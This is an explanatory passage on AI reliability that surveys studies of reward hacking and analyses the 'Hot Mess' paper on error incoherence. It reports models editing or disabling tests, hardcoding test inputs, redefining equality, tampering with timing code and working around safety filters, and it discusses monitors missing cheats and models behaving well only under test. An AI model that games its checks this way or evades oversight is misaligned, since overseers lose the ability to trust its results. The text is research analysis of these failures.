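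Training can teach this kind of behaviour. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small task to study how in *Countdown-Code*. The model receives some numbers and a target, and must combine the numbers into an expression that equals the target. It also receives a file with the test for its answer. Given 2, 3, 7 and a target of 19, the model can solve the task honestly with 3 × 7 − 2. But it can also change the target to 12 and add the three numbers, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. All three approaches earn the same reward, because the training program checks only whether the test passes.

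Let q be the chance that the model cheats during reinforcement learning and s the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. If cheating always works, the average reward is

q + (1 − q) × s

Increasing q raises this average by 1 − s times the increase, so training favours cheating as long as honest attempts sometimes fail. Sampling may produce the first cheat by chance, but the reward then makes cheating more common.

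Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then tried training the others in two stages, first on about 15,600 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and then with reinforcement learning. o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and the researchers kept every answer that passed its test, so about 1.2% of the examples were cheats. After both stages, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on more than 96% of problems, while Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated.

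### How often models cheat

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that METR tested an early version of o3 and found attempts at reward hacking in about 1% of all runs, though the rate varied widely between tasks. In 5 of 24 runs at speeding up a GPU routine, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded almost no time.

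*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured cheating by giving agents tasks they could not pass honestly. It changed the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong value, such as 5 where the task requires 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests demand both 4 and 5. The agents were told to put the written task first and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant they had disobeyed. Each version had 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems.

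Anthropic also uses impossible coding tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for that model and Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers ordinary work, reporting what the company found when it monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1.

| Model | Setting | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | All METR tasks | about 1% |
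| o3 | METR's GPU routine | 21% |
| o3 | Training script, independent test | 100% |
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench, one-off | 76% |
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench, conflicting | 54% |
| GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench, one-off | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-bench, conflicting | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's impossible coding tasks | 45.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's impossible coding tasks | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Monitored use at Anthropic | below 0.01% |

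Much of this range comes from differences in what each figure counts. The high rates are the share of runs in which the agent cheated, on tasks that invite cheating or can't be completed honestly. The last row covers a related behaviour in everyday work, and gives the share of single model responses that worked around safety filters or permission checks. If 0.01% of responses broke the rules and the violations were spread evenly, about 2% of runs with 200 responses would contain one. Anthropic says the workarounds were aimed at completing the user's task rather than at any independent goal.

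Monitoring can also miss cheating. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for it in transcripts, and the models caught 86–89% of it on the shorter problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the framework's treatment of misalignment as "exploratory".

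*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking by coding agents, found that hacking generally declined as models solved more problems. But the paper could not rule out that the hacking had only moved to harder tasks, so a falling rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost the tendency to cheat.

### Why a wrong goal can appear in only some runs

Suppose an agent cheats in 30% of its runs at a task. Sampling determines which runs those are, but training made cheating that likely. At o3's rate of tampering on the GPU routine, a single run would show no tampering 79% of the time and five runs would all show none 31% of the time, so a short test can miss a wrong goal.

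Greedy decoding affects cheating the same way it affects other errors. If cheating depends on a single choice, the agent would always cheat on tasks where cheating is the more probable option and never on the others, so its overall cheating rate could rise or fall.

Running the agent several times and keeping the highest-scoring run makes the problem worse. If 30% of runs cheat and cheating always gets the top score, then 83% of the time the best of five runs is a run that cheated.

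Khalifa and colleagues tested how much training matters. They removed the cheating examples, about 1% of the total, from the o4-mini answers used for training, retrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest and repeated the same reinforcement learning. With these examples included, the model had almost always cheated. Without them, cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the problems without cheating.

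Chance can have a lasting effect if an agent remembers earlier runs. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on text games in which a program can verify cheating. When the models kept a memory between games, they tended to cheat again once they had started. If an agent had a 5% chance of starting to cheat in each game and never stopped afterwards, it would have a 64% chance of cheating by the twentieth game. When it started would depend on sampling, but the later cheating would also depend on what the agent had stored in memory.

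### Separating a wrong goal from noise

Random slips do not consistently raise an agent's score. A careless edit to the code that reads the clock is as likely to crash the program or make it look slower as to make it look faster. If nearly all of an agent's deviations raise its score, chance is a poor explanation. Checking this requires counting all deviations, because a search for suspiciously high scores finds only the ones that raised the score.

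The Countdown results meet that condition, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3% of all problems with greedy decoding. When it cheated, it nearly always removed the check from the test file, as one would expect if it had learned a particular trick. A smaller Qwen model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone always changed the target instead.

An agent can cheat in different ways toward the same goal. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each in more than 14% of their cheats. They edited the tests, wrote special cases for the test inputs, made functions return different results on successive calls, or redefined equality so that a value matched whatever the test expected. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5's code would look erratic if you compared its runs, but all four methods make the tests pass.

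Cheating should also respond to incentives and wording. Any change to a prompt alters a model's probabilities, so a change in cheating is more informative if ordinary performance stays the same. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. The loosest told the model to follow the written task and pass all the tests, while the strictest told it to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. The prompts made no statistically significant difference to the models' scores on the original, solvable problems.

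Wording had less effect on the SWE-bench tasks, where a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting agents end the run and ask for human help lowered GPT-5's rate to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

In most other experiments, too, telling the model not to hack reduced hacking. In *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, o3 hacked a chess test in 72% of runs, but in 12% when told not to cheat. On Anthropic's impossible desktop tasks, however, Opus 4.6 hacked more often with an instruction against hacking (31.6%) than without one (24.0%).

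Studies disagree on whether agents cheat more on harder tasks, and incentives may explain why. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found more cheating on harder tasks for most models, while *ImpossibleBench* found more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. In the games used in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, honest play is less likely to win when the task is harder, so the agent gains more by cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, honest work never passes, so difficulty mainly affects how hard it is to find a cheat that works.

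Changing the temperature tests the role of sampling more directly. If random draws caused the cheating, greedy decoding should reduce it. Khalifa and colleagues compared greedy decoding with a temperature of 1 for their two cheating models:

| Model | Greedy | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 96.3% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 60.7% | 60.0% |

Without sampling, the larger model cheated more. Its most probable answer was usually a cheat, and sampling sometimes produced a different answer, though not necessarily an honest one. The smaller model's rate hardly changed. It may have responded the same way to most problems with or without sampling, or cheating may have increased on some problems and decreased on others. Both models are small and the task was short, and users can't repeat the test on leading reasoning models that don't let them set the temperature. A behavior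 that persists when the temperature changes also doesn't prove that the model has a wrong goal, because a model that misunderstands a question can give the same wrong answer at any temperature.

Correcting the reward and retraining the model addresses the suspected cause. Khalifa and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the model tampered with a file. In the simple model above, with a penalty of c, honest work earns more reward on average than cheating when s is greater than 1 − c. A penalty of 0.25 therefore works only if honest attempts succeed more than 75% of the time, while a penalty of 0.75 works if they succeed more than 25% of the time. In the experiments, every penalty brought cheating below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. Honest performance kept improving during this training.

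The penalty also reduced cheating on problems outside the training task. On HumanEval, the share of passing solutions that a monitor model classed as cheats fell from 38% to 15% as the penalty increased. Most of these cheats copied expected values from the visible tests, whereas the penalty targeted file tampering. The model had apparently learned a broader tendency to exploit tests, and the corrected reward weakened it.

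A lower rate of cheating after retraining may also mean that the model has learned to refrain from cheating in situations like those in training. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one participant suggests that training for capability creates a drive towards reward, which safety training can undo "or at least mask". Another replies that the drive is "definitely not completely undone" and that how much of it is masked remains the biggest question. Testing the model on new kinds of task, and again after further training for capability, would show whether the cheating returns.

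### Could the agent just be confused?

Some apparent cheating may come from misreading the task, like the failures on desktop tasks where the grader accepted only one interpretation of a vague instruction. In *EvilGenie*, every model hacked far more often on ambiguous problems than on the 145 clear ones, although only 9 problems were ambiguous.

Models could also be confused by the tasks in ImpossibleBench, because programmers often treat tests as defining what code should do. One task was to stop Django's MySQL code from using outdated option names, but the altered test expected an outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied the test and cited backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had misunderstood the task or made up an excuse.

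The loosest LiveCodeBench prompt was also contradictory, since no program could both follow the written task and pass all the tests. But when Zhong and colleagues removed the instruction to pass the tests, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time. On SWE-bench, the strict prompt instructed agents to stop if the tests were flawed, but the scaffold kept reporting failures and prompting the agent to try again. This conflict may have caused much of GPT-5's cheating there, because the cheating mostly disappeared once the agent had an accepted way to stop.

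A confused agent and an agent with the wrong goal should respond differently to the same changes. Explaining the task should help a confused agent, but threatening it with punishment should help little, because it doesn't know that it is doing anything wrong. An agent that pursues the score should respond to the threat even if it learns nothing new about the task.

*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* reports that telling o3 it couldn't copy the reference model and had to train its own didn't reduce reward hacking, and neither did fully rewriting the instructions. Adding "Any attempt on cheating will result in disqualification" reduced it from 10 of 10 runs to 3 of 10. If the warning had no effect, a drop this large would happen by chance in about one of 650 such comparisons. The warning didn't explain what counted as cheating, so o3 could apparently already tell in at least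 some runs.

This is evidence against simple confusion, but it comes from one model and one task, and the researcher checked the judge on only a few examples. o3 may also have treated the task as a game in which shortcuts were allowed unless someone ruled them out. A stronger experiment would vary the clarity of the instructions and the penalty for cheating independently, across many tasks. It would also include versions in which the tempting misreading lowers the score. A confused agent would still make the mistake there, while an agent pursuing the score would avoid it.

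## Measuring how much of an AI's error is random

An agent's errors should tend to vary more between attempts if they come from chance than if they come from a wrong goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures this by dividing models' errors into a part that repeats and a part that varies between attempts, then tests how the balance changes with reasoning length and model size. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic and mainly covers reasoning models from mid-2025: Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and versions of Qwen3 with up to 32 billion parameters.

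### Bias, variance and error incoherence

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has bias, and one whose readings scatter around the true weight has variance. If error means the squared distance from the right result, the average error is always the sum of two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance of single results from their own average. Hägele and colleagues define a model's error incoherence as

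error incoherence = variance / error

For a set of questions, the measure is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. It is 0 when every error repeats exactly, and 1 when the average result is right and all the error comes from scatter around it.

In textbook statistics, the variance usually comes from training a model again on different data. Here the model stays fixed and the variance comes from repeated attempts at the same question. What differed between attempts depended on the experiment:

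| Task | Attempts | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU (multiple choice) | 30 per question | Sampling, and the example questions in the prompt (10 sets, 3 samples with each) |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 30 per task | Complete runs of the agent |
| Questions about AI safety | 30 per question | Repeated requests with the same prompt |
| Imitating an optimizer | 4,096 | The starting point, with no sampling |

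MMLU tests general knowledge. The safety questions ask, for example, whether a model would accept changes to its training goals. These are the only questions where the researchers varied just the sampling, and even there, rounding on the companies' servers could have added differences. On GPQA and MMLU, some of the variance comes from changing the prompt.

### On a pass-or-fail task, it is the success rate

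Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so that the right result is 1 and the average result is p. Then

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

error incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

On a single task of this kind, error incoherence is simply the success rate.

| Success rate | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
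|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

An agent that improves from 10% to 90% becomes nine times as "incoherent", although its variance is the same as before.

Over several tasks, the random share of an agent's error is the sum of p(1 − p) divided by the sum of 1 − p, where p is its chance of success on each task. This equals the chance that a rerun succeeds after a failure. That chance was between 11% and 21% for the agents on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, so about four fifths or more of their error was bias. Hägele and colleagues write in a blog post that variance dominates errors on long tasks. Their models and scoring were different, but the coding and command-line results here don't fit that description when scored by whether the whole task succeeded.

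The derivation applies directly to the paper's coding experiment, but at the level of single unit tests rather than whole tasks. The researchers recorded which of a task's tests each run passed and calculated the squared error for each test. Scoring tests separately can make a repeated failure look partly random. Suppose an agent never fixes the bug, so the one test for it fails in every run, and the agent also breaks each of ten other tests in one run out of ten. Bias² is then 1 + 10 × 0.01 = 1.1 and variance is 10 × 0.09 = 0.9. Error incoherence is therefore 0.9 / (1.1 + 0.9) = 0.45, even though the agent fails the task in every run.

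On multiple-choice questions, the main measure uses a logarithmic penalty, −ln q, where q is the probability the model gives to the right answer. The researchers asked the Claude and OpenAI models to state a probability for each option. Qwen3 chose a single letter, which counts as a probability of 1 for that letter and 0 for the rest. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the calculation adds 10⁻¹² to each probability, so a wrong letter costs about 27.6. If p_right is how often the model picks the right letter and p_top how often it picks its favourite letter, the definitions then give roughly

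error incoherence = (1 − p_top) / (1 − p_right)

The researchers also calculated a version with squared error, known as the Brier score. The table shows both calculations for a model that answers with single letters.

| How the model answers a four-option question | Squared error | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise one wrong option | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Right 30% of the time, otherwise one wrong option | 0.30 | 0.43 |
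| Picks all four options equally often | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Never right, picks the three wrong options equally often | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Always picks the same wrong option | 0 | 0 |

The two versions can differ a lot on a single question, but Hägele and colleagues found the same general trends with both. In the fourth row, much of the error counts as random even though trying again would never produce the right answer.

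### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The paper's most consistent finding is that error incoherence rises with the length of reasoning. The researchers sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, divided them into equal groups and calculated error incoherence for each group. It rose with length in multiple-choice tests, in the safety questions and in coding, where they measured length by the number of actions the agent took. On GPQA, the rise was almost identical for all sizes of Qwen3.

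A LessWrong commenter, sohaib imran, argued that the result is trivial because models reason for longer on harder questions. On this argument, harder questions bring more mistakes, those mistakes are variance, and nothing suggests that deliberate misbehaviour would increase as well. But the measure counts a mistake as bias if the model repeats it, so the finding could have gone the other way. On a single pass-or-fail task, for example, making the task harder lowers p, the chance of passing, and so lowers error incoherence.

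A rise in error incoherence also doesn't mean that systematic errors became rarer. Suppose a model is always right on 90 of 100 easy questions and always wrong on the other 10. Its total error is 10, all of it bias. On 100 hard questions, it is right half the time on each, so its total error is 50, of which 25 is bias and 25 is variance. Between the easy and hard questions, error incoherence rises from 0 to 0.5, but bias also rises, from 10 to 25. Similarly, on GPQA, both bias and variance increased with reasoning length, and variance increased faster.

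To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer half had much higher error incoherence but about the same accuracy. On the coding tasks, this means that success rates on individual tests were closer to 50% in the longer half. If short runs always pass one test and always fail another, while long runs pass each test half the time, both average 50% success, but error incoherence is 0 for the short runs and 0.5 for the long ones.

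This comparison rules out differences between questions, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes less consistent errors. A coding run may be long because a tool failed or an early step went wrong. On a multiple-choice question, a short argument may plausibly support only one option, while longer arguments can support several. The short attempts would then agree because of the question, whichever model produced them.

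The researchers also changed the length of reasoning directly, by raising the reasoning budget in the companies' software. Accuracy improved, and error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Incoherence should have risen if longer reasoning by itself made errors less consistent. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget helps models go back and correct mistakes, but counting how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning did not clearly support this.

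### Do larger models make less consistent errors?

The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error incoherence on the easiest MMLU questions but tended to have higher error incoherence on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than model size did.

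Ordinary learning could produce both trends. Suppose a small model is right 80% of the time on each of 20 easy questions and never right on 5 others, perhaps because the answer key is wrong. Its error incoherence is 0.36. A larger model that always gets the 20 right still misses the other 5 every time, so its error incoherence is 0. On hard questions, a small model may succeed 10% of the time and a larger one 50%, which raises error incoherence from 0.1 to 0.5. The larger model is more accurate in both cases, and its goals need not differ from the small model's.

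Before these experiments, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who also co-wrote the 2026 paper, proposed a "hot mess theory" that intelligence brings inconsistency. He tested it by asking acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five people ranked them by intelligence and six by coherence, defined as how well a single, consistent goal explains their behaviour. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent.

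Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study and noted that the raters disagreed widely about coherence. Clever behaviour may also look incoherent to people who don't understand its purpose. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* objected that the concept treats a thermostat as highly coherent, although a thermostat seems to pursue a goal only in the narrow conditions it was built for. An AI can also become less coherent without having less effect. Sohl-Dickstein describes effective capability as roughly total capability times the share applied coherently, so if total capability grows tenfold and that share halves, effective capability grows fivefold.

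Hägele and colleagues also ran a controlled test in which they trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer, a program that searches for the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl by taking repeated steps downhill. The transformers had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters and were trained on 20,000 optimizer paths of 4,096 steps, predicting each step as a string of digits. Each transformer then took 2,048 steps of its own from each starting point. As the transformers got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so error incoherence rose. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

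Part of the rise in error incoherence may instead reflect better imitation of the original optimizer. That optimizer takes steps of a fixed length, so it can't settle at the lowest point and keeps moving around it. Averaged over starting points on all sides, its final position would be close to the lowest point, and nearly all of its small remaining error would count as variance. A perfect imitator would therefore have an error incoherence close to 1.

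The LessWrong user RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the experiment's small transformers missed the target because they lacked ability, so their bias isn't a model for an AI that competently pursues a wrong goal. RobertM also argues that the paper's summary emphasises the few results in which larger models had less consistent errors. Sohl-Dickstein replied that errors clearly become less consistent with intelligence in two of the three settings, and that only one setting is mixed. However, the two clear results come from the opinion survey and the optimizer experiment, and the mixed setting is the only one with full-sized language models.

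The paper also argues from theory that almost none of the ways a system could behave over time consistently optimize one goal, so we shouldn't expect an AI to do so without considerable effort. RobertM quotes Claude Opus 4.5's reply that almost none of them produce grammatical English either, yet training achieves that. Sohl-Dickstein accepted this and said the point was that every such property takes work. If so, the argument gives no reason to expect consistent goals to be harder to train than good grammar.

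### Averaging answers

Combining several attempts reduces variance. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as statistical theory predicts, while bias stayed the same.

On a two-option question that a model gets right 70% of the time, bias² is 0.09 and variance is 0.21, so error incoherence (the share of error due to variance) is 0.70. Averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.05 and error incoherence to 0.37. Averaging 32 cuts error incoherence to 0.07 and leaves an error close to 0.09, nearly all of it bias. Yet a majority vote over those 32 answers would nearly always be right. Bias in this sense includes errors that voting can remove, so low error incoherence doesn't prove that a model consistently favors a wrong answer.

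Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical for agents, because an agent can't usually reset the world and act again.

### What a ratio leaves out

Error incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, regardless of how large the error is. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked why this should reassure anyone that the model won't pursue harmful goals. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position, because any wrong goal would vary between copies of the model and over time.

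The reply has some force when serious harm requires many runs to contribute to the same outcome, but much less when one run is enough. If an agent deletes a customer's data in 1% of runs, its error incoherence on that task is 0.99, and it still deletes data about 1,000 times in 100,000 runs. Its error incoherence would also be 0.99 if it leaked a password, or only misspelled a name, in 1% of runs.

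An agent with high variance can still be pursuing a goal. An agent that cheats in 30% of its runs at a task and works honestly in the rest has an error incoherence of 0.70, even if every cheat aims at a higher score. Agent A, whose failures were all bad luck, has the same error incoherence. A commenter on RobertM's post adds that randomizing can be the best strategy, as in games where a predictable player loses. A player using that strategy would vary its moves a great deal in pursuit of one goal.

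The amount of variance also depends on what the evaluator compares between runs. GPT-5's four ways of cheating on coding tests and the changing search terms of Yagubyan's office agents would count as variance if the evaluator compared wording or method, but not if the evaluator compared outcomes.

An agent with a goal should pursue it across different tasks, but error incoherence compares only attempts at the same task. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent can be more consistent within tasks than across them. An agent built on Llama-405B had a consistency score of 0.348 within tasks and only 0.071 overall, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as consistent across tasks as within them. An agent could therefore repeat the same errors on every attempt at a task without a common aim behind its errors on different tasks.

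The word "incoherence" covers several mechanisms. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier, fail to look up a fact it needed, or resolve a conflict between two rules differently each time. Repeating the instruction just before the decision would help in the first case, and a prompt to check for missing information would help in the second, but neither would settle a conflict between rules. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns that splitting variance can also mislead because some completed runs never make a genuine attempt at the task, for example when the agent runs the wrong specialist model. Leaving those runs out can bias the estimate too, because it selects runs by their outcome.

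*The Hot Mess of AI* originally used the term "incoherence", and its conference abstract still does. In the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one of the paper's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

### Goals that the tests could not show

Calculating bias requires knowing the right result, which limits the method to tasks such as multiple-choice questions and coding tests. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this restricts what they can conclude about open-ended or hidden goals. When they removed the answer options from the safety questions, they could measure only how much the meaning of the replies varied. In one multiple-choice example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected in almost every sample. They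 chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set. A model's answer about what it would do may also differ from what it does.

The hardest case is a model that behaves well during tests in order to pursue another goal later. Sohl-Dickstein argued that such a model fits the framework because it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted, which the measure would count as bias. RobertM replied to another commenter that such a model would look friendly but "incoherent" during testing. Both can be right, because if the model's only visible errors in a test are occasional slips, its error incoherence is close to 1, and the bias appears only once someone measures the harmful behaviour itself.

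That commenter, who defended the paper, thought inconsistent failures were some evidence against the idea that models become capable faster than they learn the right goals. If they did, their failures should look competent and consistent, like those of the agent that ran past the coin. But the commenter called this "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI. It is weaker still because error incoherence depends on the success rate, so a model with no wrong goal can have high or low incoherence depending on how difficult its questions are.

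### The inference about research priorities

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They infer that research on reward hacking and goal misspecification becomes more important relative to research on restraining a perfect optimizer of the wrong goal.

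The inference depends on dividing bias further into the gap between what the model does and what training rewarded, and the gap between what training rewarded and what people wanted. The researchers expect better models to shrink both the variance and the first gap, which would leave the second as the main source of error. The argument is reasonable, but it would hold whether today's error incoherence were 0.2 or 0.8. The researchers also believe their own tasks had no meaningful misspecification, so their experiments didn't measure the problem they recommend working on. The measured rates of cheating on coding tasks support that recommendation more directly.

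### Does high variance point to the sampler?

High error incoherence shows that results differ between attempts, but sampling and other sources of variation can both cause this. On the multiple-choice tests, the example questions in the prompt changed. On the coding tasks, tools and machines could behave differently from run to run. In the optimizer experiment, the transformers used greedy decoding, so all the variance came from the starting points, and error incoherence still rose with model size and the number of steps.

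*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) attributes mixed outcomes to sampling. It measured how closely agents kept to a task's "canonical path" in three runs. The standard deviation of this measure was 0.086 when all three runs succeeded, 0.099 when all three failed and 0.109 when the outcomes were mixed. The higher variation in mixed outcomes fits the sampling explanation, but the differences are small. Runs with different outcomes would also tend to take different steps if a slow tool or a changed web page, rather than sampling, had caused them to diverge.

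If sampling and every other source of variation were turned off, any model that still made errors would repeat them on every run, so its error incoherence would be 0. Its total error would fall only if its most probable answers were right often enough, as with greedy decoding. High error incoherence therefore doesn't show that sampling caused the errors.

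## How the explanation affects the choice of safety measures

People who run agents can't tell from high variance alone what caused it, but they still have to decide how to prevent the next failure. They will lower the temperature if they blame sampling, or retrain the model if they blame the reward.

### What each cause suggests

| Suspected cause | Measure it suggests | Failures that remain |
|---|---|---|
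| Sampling | Lower the temperature, or vote over several runs | Errors that are the model's most likely choice |
| Numerical differences | Batch-invariant kernels | Every error the model makes, now repeated exactly |
| Changes in the environment | Stable machines, tools that recover from timeouts | Errors that occur when everything else works |
| Unclear instructions | Clearer instructions, clarifying questions | Errors on requests the model understood |
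| Systematic error | Tests on more varied inputs, further training | Errors on inputs that nobody tested |
| Wrong goals | Corrected rewards, audits of what the agent did | Misbehaviour that appears only outside training and audits |

A wrong diagnosis can make a failure harder to notice. Suppose a coding agent makes a single choice between fixing the bug and editing the tests, and on a set of tasks it edits the tests in 30% of its runs. The team blames sampling and switches to greedy decoding. The agent stops cheating on those tasks, its results stop varying, and the team thinks it has solved the problem. On new tasks where cheating is the more probable choice, the agent now cheats every time.

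A team can also make the opposite mistake. If a tool times out in some runs and the team retrains the model on those failures, the timeouts will continue.

Some measures also have drawbacks. Deterministic kernels can make a busy server several times slower, and voting favors the model's most common answer even when that answer is wrong. How researchers explain unreliability can also affect what they choose to study. For example, Hägele and colleagues used their results on inconsistent errors to argue for more work on reward hacking.

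### Fixed steps in place of model decisions

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, has moved some decisions in its agent product, Agentforce, out of the language model. In a guide for customers, two of its product managers, Kharrat and van Leuken, write that reliability typically means "providing the same result for the same input". They add that agents don't necessarily work that way because language models are non-deterministic by nature. At the highest of the guide's six levels of control, called Agent Script, a company writes steps that the agent must follow whatever the customer says, such as verifying the customer's identity first. The model still interprets messages and writes replies.

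The Information reported that Salesforce executives had begun telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, the executive Sanjna Parulekar gave the models' inherent randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions as the main reasons. The company also struggled with "drift", in which an agent strays from its task when a user asks distracting questions.

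Agents can ignore instructions or drift without any randomness. An agent can ignore the same instruction on every run, and a distracting question changes the input, so a fully deterministic agent could lose focus the same way each time. In *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, Morgan quotes Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, who denied that the company had lost trust in the models. Thattai said the models reason less consistently as processes become more complex, and that 90% consistency is not acceptable in healthcare or financial services.

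Salesforce also has a commercial reason to offer predictability. Its vice president Nancy Xu says in Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025) that building predictable agents at scale is one of the biggest barriers for companies that have tried them.

Fixed steps protect against more than sampling randomness. If ordinary code checks a customer's identity, the agent can't skip the check because of an unlucky token, a misread instruction or a wrong goal. But the code repeats any mistake its author made, and the model can still misunderstand what the customer wants. The lower levels in Kharrat and van Leuken's guide include clearer instructions and access to company data, which address other causes of failure. Salesforce's measures therefore cover more causes of failure than its definition of reliability does.

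### A draft rule that requires identical outputs

European medicines inspectors went further than Salesforce. In July 2025, they published draft rules on AI in drug manufacturing, written with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), whose members include regulators outside Europe. PIC/S's *Annex 22* applies to critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or the integrity of data. Its drafters reason in three steps:

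1. The rules cover models that give identical outputs for identical inputs.
2. Companies should not use models that might give different outputs in critical applications.
3. "Following the above", the rules don't cover generative AI and large language models, and companies should not use those in critical applications either.

The third step doesn't follow for every language model. With greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels, a model on fixed hardware and software gives identical outputs for identical inputs. The third step excludes such a model even though it would pass the test in the first step.

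A model that gives identical outputs can still be unsafe. A system that inspects tablets, for example, could miss the same type of crack every time. The draft's other requirements would catch many such errors. Companies must test a model on data that include rare variations, measure its performance on relevant subgroups, and show that it does at least as well as the process it replaces.

Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that drug makers already control processes that vary, including biological tests and the work of their own staff, by setting acceptable limits and monitoring whether the process stays within them. Drapeau sees other obstacles as harder, and turning off sampling would remove none of them. A company can't prove that its test cases were absent from a language model's training data. The model's explanation of an answer may not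 reflect how it produced that answer, and high token probability doesn't mean a statement is true. The supplier can also change the model without the company knowing.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a different approach in draft guidance from January 2025. As Drapeau describes it, a company would assess whether a model is credible for one defined use, and would need more evidence where the risk is greater.

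The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is reconsidering the exclusion. Responses to its 2025 consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI, and it held a workshop on the subject on 30 June and 1 July 2026. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists questions for experts, including how reliably guardrails can contain wrong recommendations and fabricated data, what should happen when guardrails fail, and whether some decisions are so critical that no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. These questions apply equally to a model that makes the same mistake every time and to one whose mistakes vary.

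In June, EMA (2026) planned to publish the annex in early 2027. According to Drapeau, no final version had appeared as of 11 August, so the exclusion was still the published draft position.

### The Princeton submissions

In March 2026, the Princeton researchers who had measured agents' consistency made two submissions to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

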